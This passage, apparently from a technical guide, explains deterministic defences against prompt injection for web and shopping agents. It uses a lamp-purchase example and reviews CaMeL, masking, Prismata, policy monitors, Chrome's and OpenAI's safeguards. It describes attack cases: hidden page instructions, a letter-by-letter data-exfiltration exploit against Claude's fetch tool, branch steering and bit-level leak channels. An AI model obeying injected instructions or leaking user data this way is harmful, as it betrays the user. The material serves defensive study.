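    return (record.company_number == number
            and record.company_status == "active"
            and record.company_status_detail is None)
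```

The pattern for the number is slightly too strict, because some genuine numbers begin with letters, such as SC for companies registered in Scotland. A developer would want to allow these prefixes.

The Companies House reference page lists twelve possible values for a company's status, including "dissolved", "liquidation" and "administration", and marks the field as optional. Code that refuses only dissolved companies would therefore accept a record with no status, which code that requires "active" would refuse.

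A company with the status "active" can also have the value "active-proposal-to-strike-off" in a separate field for status details, which means that it may soon be removed from the register. The function above refuses if this field contains anything. This also blocks a company that has merely converted to a public one, so a developer might choose to allow the value for that conversion. Two more fields record whether the registered office address is in dispute and whether post can reach it. A problem with either is a good reason to ask the user.

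Much of the rest is free text, including the company's name, its previous names and its address. Companies choose their own names and supply many of these details, so an attacker could have written the text even though it arrives from a government server. Instead of this text, the model needs at most a yes or no from the code on whether the register has an active company under this number.

### Comparing the order with the limit

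Suppose the shop charges £48.00 for the lamp and £5.95 for delivery, and the user's limit is £60. The code compares them in pence:

```
def order_allowed(order, request):
    parts = [order.item_pence, order.delivery_pence]    # 4800 and 595
    if not all(is_whole_number(p) and p >= 0 for p in parts):
        return False
    total = sum(parts)                                  # 5395
    return (total > 0
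            and order.currency == "GBP"
            and order.total_pence == total
            and request.spent_pence + total <= request.limit_pence)   # 6000
```

The total is 4,800 + 595 = 5,395 pence, which is under 6,000, so the order passes with 605 pence to spare.

Storing amounts in whole pence avoids rounding errors, which are common because most programming languages store decimal fractions only approximately. For example, 0.10 + 0.20 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so an order that exactly matched the limit might fail. The currency check prevents a larger mistake, such as accepting a charge of 53.95 Kuwaiti dinars under a £60 limit when a dinar is worth more than two pounds. Adding up the parts again catches an order whose stated total includes an unlisted fee.

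All these numbers must come from the payment order, the record the code is about to send to the bank or payment service. The code should make a copy of the order that nothing can change, check that copy, and then send it. If the shop raises the delivery charge afterwards, it has to request a new payment, which goes through the same checks.

If the agent can start two payments at once, both may pass the check before the code adds either one to the running total, and the user could pay £107.90 despite a £60 limit. The code should handle one payment at a time, from the first check until it has recorded the amount.

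None of this works if the agent types the user's card number into the shop's own checkout form, because the shop then decides how much to charge. The card issuer has to enforce the limit instead, for example with a single-use card number that can't be charged more than £60.

### A real company number on a fake site

Company numbers are public, so anybody can copy one. In 2021 a site called the Bicycle Company UK took money for bicycles it didn't have, using the address and registration details of a genuine firm. Singletrack World's *Is the Bicycle Company UK Britain's Biggest Cycling Scam?* (2021) quotes the firm's statement and reports that its staff were getting up to five calls a day from people who had lost money. Car Dealer (2024) describes the same fraud against Cocasa Ltd, a motor trader that had no website of its own. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) warns business owners in *Help!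 A fake online shop is misusing my name* that this kind of fraud is difficult to prevent.

If the lamp shop did this, `company_active` would correctly return true, because the number does belong to an active company. The register has no field for a company's website or bank account, so it can't show whether the site or the payee is connected to that company.

A fraudster can also register a new company, which gets its own genuine company number. Companies House's *Our new powers in action tackling company cloning* (2025) describes criminals who set up companies with names that often differed from those of well-known restaurant brands by a single character or punctuation mark. New directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, according to *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* (2025). This makes it harder to run a company under a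 false name, but it doesn't connect a company to a website.

The table shows what each check would do with a new fake shop that uses a real company's number and charges £53.95.

| Check | The exact question it answers | Result for the fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing | Is this address on Google's lists now? | Passes until Google finds it |
| Companies House | Does an active company have this number? | Passes |
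| Payment order | Is the total within the limit, in pounds? | Passes |
| Trusted link | Does this site, or this payee, belong to the company the user means to pay? | Fails |

The last check needs a record, from a source other than the site, that connects the site to the business. Such records exist for financial firms. When the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, warned about fraudsters posing as UK Finance Online Limited, it said they had no connection with the real company of that name and gave that company's registration number. The FCA also published the real company's web address, which code could compare with the address of the page. The FCA warns that fraudsters may claim the contact details on the official register are out of date. That claim might mislead a model, but it would not change the result of an exact comparison.

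Lamp shops have no such official list, so the developer has to find the link elsewhere. The user may have typed the shop's address, the developer may keep a list of shops that a person has checked, or a payment company may have verified which business owns the account. The whole purchase could then look like this:

```
def buy(request, page, order):
    order = frozen_copy(order)
    if lookup(page.final_url) != "not listed":
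        return "refused: site"
    if not company_active(order.company_number):
        return "refused: company"
    if not order_allowed(order, request):
        return "refused: amount"
    if not trusted_payee(page.final_url, order.payee):
        if not user_approves(order):
            return "refused: payee"
    request.spent_pence = request.spent_pence + order.total_pence
    payments.send(order)
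```

Here `trusted_payee` looks in a table that links domains to payees, which the model can't edit. A shop the user has never bought from is usually missing from the table, so the code shows the user the real payee and amount and waits for approval. The user may still approve a fraudulent shop, but the limit keeps the loss to £60.

### OpenAI's check on links

The same approach can stop an agent from leaking data through the addresses it fetches. In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule based on exact addresses rather than a list of well-known sites. Besides the problem with redirects, OpenAI objects that a strict list produces many false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings without reading them.

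OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, so an address it has already recorded existed independently of the user's conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's private data. If an injected instruction has just made the model build an address ending in the user's home postcode, that address won't be in the crawler's records.

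Before ChatGPT fetches a page or image automatically, code looks up the exact address in the index. If the address is there, the fetch goes ahead. If it isn't, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The code doesn't have to determine whether a site is trustworthy or whether a string of characters is a secret. The lookup also meets the conditions for a deterministic check, provided that the attacker can't get the user's data into the index beforehand.

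Some harmless links fail the test because many useful addresses are new or personal, such as the results page of a search for lamps under £60. Some site owners also ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

OpenAI claims only that the safeguard prevents quiet leaks through the address. The safeguard doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop the page from misleading the agent. The lamp shop's page, including its hidden line, could easily be in the index.

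The safeguard also leaves a small leak, which OpenAI acknowledges in its paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Embrace The Red explains that an attacker who already has many pages in the index can learn a little from which one the agent fetches, even though every address is public. If a site has *n* such pages, one fetch can reveal at most log₂ *n* bits, or five bits for 32 pages. Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or refusing to fetch the same address twice in one session, which would make the leak slower and less reliable.

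A safeguard like this also has to cover every way of fetching. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but Embrace The Red found that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone didn't use it. OpenAI now applies the current check to page visits in its Atlas browser, and to both searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool.

Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's fetch tool, which was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Anthropic's search tool had returned. Ayush Paul found that it also followed links on pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). This weakened the rule, because anyone who controlled such a page could add addresses to the allowed list. Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out information about the user one letter at a time, and presented following them as a way for AI assistants to log in. The site showed these instructions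 only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

The code applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule accepted links from fetched pages, so the attacker could add addresses to the permitted list. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, changed the rule to exclude those links.

The developer of the lamp agent can use Anthropic's corrected rule without running a crawler. Code keeps a list of the addresses in the user's messages and in the search company's results, and the fetch tool blocks all others. The agent can't follow a link from the shop's page to its delivery terms unless the search also returned that address, so it may have to ask the user for a link that is visible on the page.

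## Passing facts from a page without passing instructions

The shop's page is the only place to find out whether the lamp takes a standard bulb and can arrive by Friday. Every shop words these facts differently, so ordinary code can't reliably extract them. A language model has to read the page, including the instruction hidden in it. The developer has to get the model's answer to the rest of the agent without also passing on the hidden instruction.

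### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request, chooses the actions and never sees untrusted content. The quarantined reader sees untrusted content but has no tools, so an attacker who takes it over can only make it return a bad answer. The controller, which is ordinary code, runs the tools, stores the results under names such as `$PAGE`, and controls what each model sees. For the lamp it might work like this:

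1. The planner asks for the shop's page. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$PAGE` and tells the planner only that the page has arrived.
2. The planner asks how many days delivery takes, and requires a whole number from 0 to 30.
3. The controller gives the question and the page to the reader. It rejects any reply except a whole number in that range, and passes a valid one, such as 3, to the planner.
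4. The planner asks for a one-sentence description of the lamp. The controller stores the reader's sentence as `$DESCRIPTION` without showing it to the planner.
5. The planner asks the controller to email the user "Delivery takes 3 days. The shop's description: `$DESCRIPTION`". The controller inserts the sentence as it sends the email.

The number in step 3 is a typed value, an answer in a fixed form that code can check. Willison lets the planner see such values, including a choice from a fixed set of categories. For free text, the planner sees only a variable name, because the text could contain another injection.

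Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo all the protection.

### Writing the plan as a program

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described a flaw in this design and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) gives their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose email address is in some meeting notes. The planner has no access to the notes, but the reader processes them, and an instruction in them can make the reader return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the planner's correct steps but sends the document to the attacker.

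In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan as a short program before any model reads untrusted content. A plan for the lamp could include this:

```
page    = fetch(shop_url)
days    = ask_reader(page, "How many days does delivery take?", whole_number(0, 30))
contact = ask_reader(page, "What is the shop's email address?", email_address)
if days > 5:
    send_email(to=contact, body="Can you deliver the lamp sooner?")
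```

The page can affect whether the agent sends this email, but it can't add a line to the program. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every variable with its source. The label on `contact` shows that it came from the page, so a rule for `send_email` can require the user's approval before the agent writes to that address.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss is modest, but it depends on CaMeL's policy rules. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking tasks. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules, and Willison worries that users who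 see too many approval requests will start to approve everything.

Garby and colleagues built a successor to CaMeL and proved its label tracking sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With its checks always on, the successor did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with checks off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

### Six design patterns

The six agent designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) all follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

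| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, but the agent can't use anything it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any results | Change the values those actions use, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each document, and code or another model combines their restricted answers | Cause a false answer about the attacker's own document |
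| Dual LLM | A planner with tools sends questions to a reader without tools | Cause false answers and write the stored text |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Cause false answers, which may select a different branch of the program |
| Context minimisation | Code removes the user's prompt from the context once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action, or place instructions in its results |

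CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. The last pattern instead deals with injections in the user's own prompt, for example in text the user pasted from a website.

Developers can combine these patterns. Map-reduce suits the lamp shop's 400 reviews, because a separate reader can judge each one and code can count the answers. A review with hidden instructions then changes one answer in 400. If a single reader processed all the reviews at once, the same instructions could change the whole result.

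### How much a typed value can carry

A typed value limits how much an attacker can communicate, and the limit has a simple measure. If an answer has *n* possible values, it carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

```
yes or no                             log₂ 2         =     1 bit
one of eight colours                  log₂ 8         =     3 bits
whole pence from 0 to 6,000           log₂ 6,001     =    12.6 bits
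200 characters of ordinary text       200 × log₂ 95  = 1,314 bits
```

The last line assumes 95 possible characters, which covers English letters, digits, punctuation and the space. Two hundred characters are plenty for an instruction that includes a web address. A price in pence has only 6,001 possible values, and the planner will treat any of them as a price.

An attacker can pass more information when the planner asks more questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. If the planner asks for a product's name one letter at a time, the attacker can spell out a sentence, even though every answer has a valid type. Nikolić and colleagues' system therefore allows at most five questions about each element of a page and at most ten options in a choice. Five such answers carry at most 5 × log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits. Code enforces both limits. The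 system also instructs the planner not to read text letter by letter, but code doesn't enforce that rule.

Numbers need a limit too, because a decimal between 0 and 100 can have about 15 digits unless the code rounds it. The developer should choose the narrowest type that can hold the answer, such as whole days for a delivery time.

Small answers can also leak information. Garby and colleagues describe how CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure. An attacker can learn one bit about a secret from whether a rule blocked a run, and could learn the whole secret by causing enough retries. A four-digit PIN would take 14 yes-or-no answers.

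The number of bits in an answer measures how freely an attacker can write it, but not how much harm it can do. If the planner requests a yes-or-no answer on whether a page belongs to the shop the user wants, a false "yes" is only one bit, but it sends the money to the wrong shop.

### Why browsing is harder

CaMeL suits tools with fixed meanings. A function called `send_email` always sends an email, so a planner can use it in a program without seeing anything first. But the effect of a click depends on the page. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at the same position can open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item. Many buttons also appear only after earlier clicks. The planner would therefore have to read the page to know what its actions will do, which CaMeL doesn't allow.

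One approach is to write the complete plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner do this, while a separate model looked at the screen and reported which case applied. An attacker can't add steps to the plan. But in an attack the researchers call branch steering, the attacker can use a fake button or a hidden element to fool the second model into choosing a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

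Blind plans also fail when something unexpected appears. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), which presents a defence called COBRA, lists as an open problem how to recover from such surprises without letting untrusted content reach the planner. Two other designs from 2026 let the planner see part of the page instead.

### Hiding what outsiders wrote

Untrusted Content Masking, a design by Nikolić and colleagues, relies on the DOM, the browser's tree of page elements. The site's owner marks the elements that hold other people's content, and code replaces each one with a placeholder such as `id: merchant-name:3`. When the researchers marked elements by hand for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 rules per site were enough.

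The planner still sees the page's layout, menus and buttons, and can click as usual. To learn something from a hidden element, it sends the reader the placeholder's name, a question and the required answer type. The reader sees only that element. It may answer with yes or no, a number, a date or one of a few options, and code discards anything else, including the reader's explanation.

The researchers first tested this on ten websites of their own, including a shop, a bank and a forum, with ten tasks on each. Half of the 100 tasks needed hidden content, such as an account number from a past payment. The agent completed about as many tasks with masking as without. Masking raised the median cost per task by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, probably because the page had less clutter.

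The researchers then tried 41 kinds of task on GitLab, where the agent again completed most of what an undefended agent could. It gave up on four that required free text from a hidden element, such as the email address of a project's most active contributor. For these, they let the reader return text if the user approved it first. The agent then matched the undefended one, but the approval step relies on the user to notice anything malicious.

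To test security, they used WASP, a set of attacks on web agents. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team changed the task to make the agent read the text containing the injection, and had another model rewrite the attacks that failed.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A warning in the prompt | 8% |
| Masking, with every element labelled correctly | 0% |
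| Masking, with the attacked element wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |

The test covered only 12 attacker goals and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the differences between the other three rows are uncertain. The zero is more convincing because it follows from the design, in which the planner never received the attacker's text. The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the labels.

When site owners don't supply the labels, a model can infer them from a page's structure. It misses some untrusted groups of elements, as described earlier, which gives an attacker a way to pass instructions to the agent. It also masks some trusted groups, so the agent has to ask extra questions. About 17% of the groups it masked on Booking.com, and 21% on GitLab, were ones the researchers had labelled as trusted.

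Untrusted Content Masking assumes an honest site owner, so it suits a large marketplace better than an unfamiliar lamp shop. The shop's owner could leave the hidden line unmarked, so a cautious developer would have to mask the whole page, and the planner would have nothing to navigate by. For such a shop, it is safer to fetch the page in code and ask the reader only typed questions about it.

### Labelling elements by their path in the page

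*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no help from the site's owner. It also uses the DOM tree, in which a path runs from the top of the tree to each button. The path to a "Buy" button might run through the main area and the product panel. Reviews are usually on a different branch, so a model can judge the button from its path without seeing the reviews.

Prismata uses this in two checks. In the first, a model gets only the user's task and the path to one button, and decides whether the task needs that button. In the second, a model works down the path one level at a time, labeling each element by who wrote it before getting the next level. A heading such as "Reviews" or a style name such as `review-card` often shows that other people's content comes next. Everything below it then gets an untrusted label without the model having to read it. No element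 can have a more trusted label than the one above it, a rule from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer security.

Code applies the stricter of the two results. It removes content the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted content read-only, and rejects any click on an element the agent isn't allowed to use.

The design fails if untrusted text lies on the path to a button and has no warning above it. The researchers examined 5,664 pages containing 90,408 pieces of untrusted content to see how common this is. Only 1.2% of the pieces were on the path to something an agent could click or fill in, and only 94 of those, about 0.1% of the total, had no warning above them. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site.

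The main test used pop-ups that tried to make the agent click them. Some offered a shortcut, some falsely announced that the task was complete, and some told the agent to ignore its instructions. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. With no attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine successes. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini and failed most tasks even without a defence, so a stronger agent might lose more or less. In a set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost from $1.11 to $1.62, and that figure depends on reusing labels from similar pages.

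The labels still come from models, and one wrong label on an important button could let an attack through. Villa and colleagues compared six models' labels with a human expert's on 20 page views. The expert agreed with 98.7% of the most precise model's decisions to leave an element available, but that model also removed about 17% of the elements the expert would have kept.

Prismata also leaves the planner more exposed than Untrusted Content Masking does. If the user asks for the best-reviewed lamp, the reviews stay in the planner's context as read-only text, and the "Buy" button stays active. An attacker who uses a review to control the planner's output can't reach the account settings, but can choose which lamp the agent buys. Villa and colleagues say their system isn't meant to stop this kind of attack.

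### Replacing the page with typed functions

Piet and colleagues propose that the planner never look at web pages and instead use a typed API for each website, with functions such as `search_products` and `add_to_cart`. As in CaMeL, the planner writes a program with these functions before any model sees the site's content. The order matters because an agent that reads the API's results before choosing its next call is still open to injections in those results.

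The researchers judged by hand whether a planner could write such a program for each of 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of real websites. They concluded that 81% needed only ordinary code and 19% also needed a reader, for example to find reviews that mention a particular complaint. None required a new plan halfway through. But they assumed a complete API for every site and didn't run an agent. One site, a forum, had 16 API functions, which covered only a third of its tasks.

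Chow, Zhu and colleagues then built a working version called Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). They wrote the missing functions by hand for four sites, often as fixed scripts that operate a browser. Across 581 tasks and three models, Baya completed 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with the same functions and 55.1% for one with only a browser. WASP attacks never affected Baya's behaviour but affected the ordinary agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, although the attackers rarely achieved their final goal.

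Chow and colleagues also compared Baya with Untrusted Content Masking on 154 GitLab tasks. Baya completed 92.9% of them at an average cost of $0.70 per task, and the masking agent completed 75.3% at about $4.00 per task. These costs don't include the work of writing and maintaining the functions for each site.

A program written in advance also handles surprises poorly. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would correct the spelling. Baya lets the planner revise a failed program up to three times. To keep injections out, it gives the planner only error messages that the trusted functions generate, and these must never repeat text from the site.

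*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) suggests that communities of developers could write and share such functions before websites provide official ones. That could work for popular sites, but nobody is likely to write them for a small lamp shop. If the shop supplied its own, it would also write their descriptions. Piet's and Chow's teams both assume the site's owner is honest.

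### When the plan is right and the answer is false

An agent's control flow is the sequence of actions it takes, and its data flow is the values those actions use. An attacker who hijacks the control flow can make the lamp agent do something the user never asked for, such as emailing a stranger. An attacker can also corrupt the data flow, leaving the plan unchanged but supplying a false price or the wrong recipient. Planner-and-reader designs block control-flow attacks if the labels are right, the code has no bugs and untrusted text never reaches a planner.

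The last condition is easy to break when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each used CaMeL. The first fetched records of job applicants from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction in the database ended up in the summary, which the second agent put into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as the user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

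The proposed fix is to send untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the next planner can't read. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. The gap left by protecting each agent separately may be small in practice, but an attacker who knows how the agents connect can target it.

False values are harder to prevent. Suppose the user lets the lamp agent choose the shop, and the planner writes a program to compare the search results. For each result, the program checks whether the page sells the right lamp and gets the total price in pence. It then picks the cheapest match.

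| Shop | What it really sells | Reader's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | The right lamp for £58.00 | Yes, 5800 |
| B | The right lamp for £56.50 | Yes, 5650 |
| C | A poor copy for £49.00, with a hidden line telling AI assistants that it is genuine | Yes, 4900 |

The program picks shop C because of a single false "yes", even though the reader returned valid types, the planner saw no untrusted text, and the payment is below the £60 limit.

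The developer can make this less likely by having the reader handle each shop in a separate call with an empty context, so that shop C's page can't change the answers about A and B. The code can also compare prices and ask the user about any that are more than 20% below the median. Here the median is £56.50, so the threshold is £45.20, and the check would catch a copy at £41 but not this one at £49.

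As another safeguard, Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking every candidate when only one can be right. In their example, a user wants to invite somebody to a project called "dotfiles", and the planner sends a yes-or-no query about each hidden project name in turn. If it stops at the first "yes", an attacker's project can take the place of the real one. If it checks every name, the code can treat a second "yes" as a sign that something is wrong. This doesn't help with the lamp, because several honest shops may sell it.

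The strongest fix is to base the decision on a fact that the shop's page can't supply. If the manufacturer publishes a list of its retailers, code can check whether the shop's domain is on it. Otherwise the choice of shop keeps its untrusted label, and the payment code can show the user the shop, the payee and the amount before it pays.

Summaries have the same weakness, because nothing restricts the text in `$DESCRIPTION`. The user reads that text, even though the planner never does. In Willison's example, the injected text contains a request for the user to paste a block of scrambled characters, which encode the user's private data, into a website in return for a funny picture. This attack works only if the model that reads the page has private data to encode, so the controller should give that model only the page and the question.

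The controller can also write the email from a fixed template, filling in the amount from the payment order and the delivery time from the reader, as in "Paid £58.00. Delivery takes 3 days." An attacker can't insert a message into this email, but the delivery time may still be wrong.

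## Limiting in code what the agent may do, and testing the limits

Paying the wrong company is more serious than getting a delivery time wrong, because the user loses money. Typed answers make such a payment less likely but don't rule it out, so the developer needs a last check at the moment the agent acts. This check is called a policy monitor, and it is code that allows or refuses every action by rule. The spending limit and the address checks described earlier are parts of a policy monitor, and a full one covers every tool the agent has.

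Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force by J. P. Anderson, who called it a reference monitor and set three requirements:

- Every action passes through it. If the payment function uses the monitor but the code that loads images contacts servers directly, an attacker can send data out through the images.
- Nobody can tamper with it. The rules can't sit in a file that the agent's own tools can edit.
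- It is small enough to verify. Someone should be able to read all of it and work out what it would do with any action.

The rules should follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The monitor therefore lists what the agent may do and refuses everything else.

### Four rules for the lamp

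The lamp errand needs four rules:

1. The agent may fetch only addresses that appear in the user's messages or the search results, and may buy only from those sites.
2. It may pay only a payee that the user has approved or that the developer has already checked.
3. Its payments may total at most £60.
4. Once it has read anything untrusted, it can't add a new recipient for emails or receipts.

The fourth rule still lets the user ask the agent to send a copy of the receipt to a flatmate. The agent looks up the flatmate's address in the user's contacts before its first search, and the list of recipients is fixed from then on. In code, the monitor might look like this:

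```
def allowed(action, task):
    if action.tool == "search":
        return True
    if action.tool == "fetch":
        return action.url in task.addresses                  # rule 1
    if action.tool == "add_recipient":
        return not task.has_read_untrusted                   # rule 4
    if action.tool == "email":
        return action.to in task.recipients                  # rule 4
    if action.tool == "pay":
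        return (action.site in task.sites                    # rule 1
                and action.payee in task.payees              # rule 2
                and 0 < action.pence <= task.pence_left      # rule 3
                and action.receipt_to in task.recipients)    # rule 4
    return False
```

Here `task` is a record that the model can't edit. The code that runs searches and fetches sets `has_read_untrusted` before it passes any result to the model. The last line refuses any tool that the developer forgot to mention.

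Suppose the model tries to buy the lamp for £58, or suppose the hidden line on the shop's page makes it request a £2 payment to a stranger instead, as a "verification fee".

| Rule | Buying the lamp | Paying the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The lamp shop, from the search results: passes | The lamp shop: passes |
| Payee | The company the user approved: passes | An unknown company: fails |
| Amount | £58: passes | £2: passes |
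| Receipt | The user's own address: passes | An address from the hidden line: fails |

The monitor allows the first payment and refuses the second. The spending limit alone would have let the fee through. After the refusal, the model gets a fixed message and can continue with the real purchase.

### How existing designs decide

In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues that uses the labels described earlier, code checks the labels on the data against a policy before each tool call. The decision to call a tool has one label, and each value in the call has its own. A policy for email can therefore require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept a message body that came from a web page.

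This works only if the model that makes the decision hasn't read the page. FIDES therefore stores an untrusted result under a variable name whenever showing it would lower the trust label of the model's context. If the model needs a fact from the result, a quarantined model reads the result and returns the fact as a typed value. The label also records the type, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted page but refuse a sentence from it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but attacks succeeded against it, as they did against the other designs, when the policy checks were off.

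*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, much like the lamp monitor, uses rules about the tool's name and the values in the call. But in Progent, a language model writes the rules. It writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

Since an attacker could influence those later proposals, code checks each one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. When the model proposes a new policy *P*′, the code tests whether

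```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)      (every call the new policy allows, the old one allowed too)
```

The test uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but somebody has to approve one that adds any. In the lamp example, changing "pay anyone up to £60" to "pay this shop up to £60" would take effect automatically, while adding permission to send email would need approval.

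In the researchers' own tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. They set Progent to approve every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. Since nobody was refusing bad requests, the 1.0% depends partly on how well the model wrote the rules.

Rules about tools don't work well for an agent that operates a browser, because its tools are clicks and keystrokes, whose effects depend on the page. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried blocking an agent from navigating directly to a site, but it got there by searching for the site and clicking the result.

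The ceLLMate system checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends. On Amazon, placing an order sends a particular kind of request to a particular address, whichever button the agent presses. The site publishes a list of which requests perform which actions, such as "place order". It also publishes ready-made policies, such as a maximum price. A model that sees no web pages picks the policies that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them. In tests, the best models picked and filled in the policies correctly more than 94% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the policies, code checks every request against them. It can also count requests, because an agent with a $50 limit per order could otherwise place two orders for $49.

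In the Amazon example, ceLLMate checks the price by reading the total from a place on the checkout page that the site specifies. That is reasonable if the site's owner is honest, but the lamp shop could display £58 and charge £95. CeLLMate also doesn't track where data came from, so a request that a policy permits goes through even when a hidden instruction caused it.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several methods that Google's Chrome combines. The main one restricts the agent to certain origins, which are roughly websites. One list contains the origins the agent may read, and another contains those where it may also click and type. If an advertisement comes from an origin on neither list, the browser doesn't pass it to the model. Code can enforce these lists, but a model decides which origins are relevant to the task. The first version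 kept only the list of origins where the agent may act.

Chrome's other main defence is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives only a description of the action, not the page, so a hidden instruction can't reach it directly. However, an attacker who has taken over the first model may still influence the details of the action, and therefore the description the critic receives. The critic also has less context to judge by, so although it might easily reject an email to a stranger during a shopping task, it might approve a payment to a plausible company name.

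Some of Chrome's checks are deterministic. Code prompts the user before the agent visits a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank's. It also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much like OpenAI's link safeguard. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission before making purchases or sending messages, so a developer shouldn't treat that pause as guaranteed.

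OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, the bluntest of these designs, turns off or restricts ChatGPT features that an attacker could use to send data out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing shows only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. Where OpenAI can't give strong deterministic guarantees, it removes the feature. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists agent mode, deep research and shopping agents among the features that stop working, so nobody could run the lamp errand in this mode.

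Lockdown Mode doesn't remove injections from the stored pages or from uploaded files, and these injections can still make an answer wrong. Data may also leave through connected apps, which administrators of company accounts control separately. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, points out that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

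| Design | What code decides by fixed rule | What depends on a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Whether the labels on a call satisfy the policy | The plan, the answers drawn from untrusted text, and the first labels |
| Progent | Whether a call matches the rules, and whether a change adds permissions | Writing the rules and approving additions |
| ceLLMate | Whether a request matches the chosen policies | Writing, choosing and confirming the policies |
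| Chrome | Whether an origin is on the list, whether a site is sensitive, and whether an address is public | Choosing the origins, reviewing actions and detecting injections |
| Lockdown Mode | Which features are off, and that browsing uses stored pages | Which apps stay connected, and what the answer says |

In each design, the code can apply its rules correctly and still allow harm if something in the right-hand column goes wrong. The lamp monitor has the same weakness at rule 2, because the user might approve a fraudulent shop.

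### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

Rule 4 takes away one ability as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. A stricter monitor would take away every tool that an injected instruction could use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that removing those tools prevents leaks under certain conditions. The proof was checked with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

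Defining a leak is the difficult part, because useful agents disclose private data on purpose. For example, the lamp agent has to give the shop a delivery address. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

```
leak:     two runs with the same attacker text but different secrets,
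          in which the attacker sees different things
secure:   if the attacker can tell two secrets apart by watching the real agent,
          they could also do so by watching the reference agent
```

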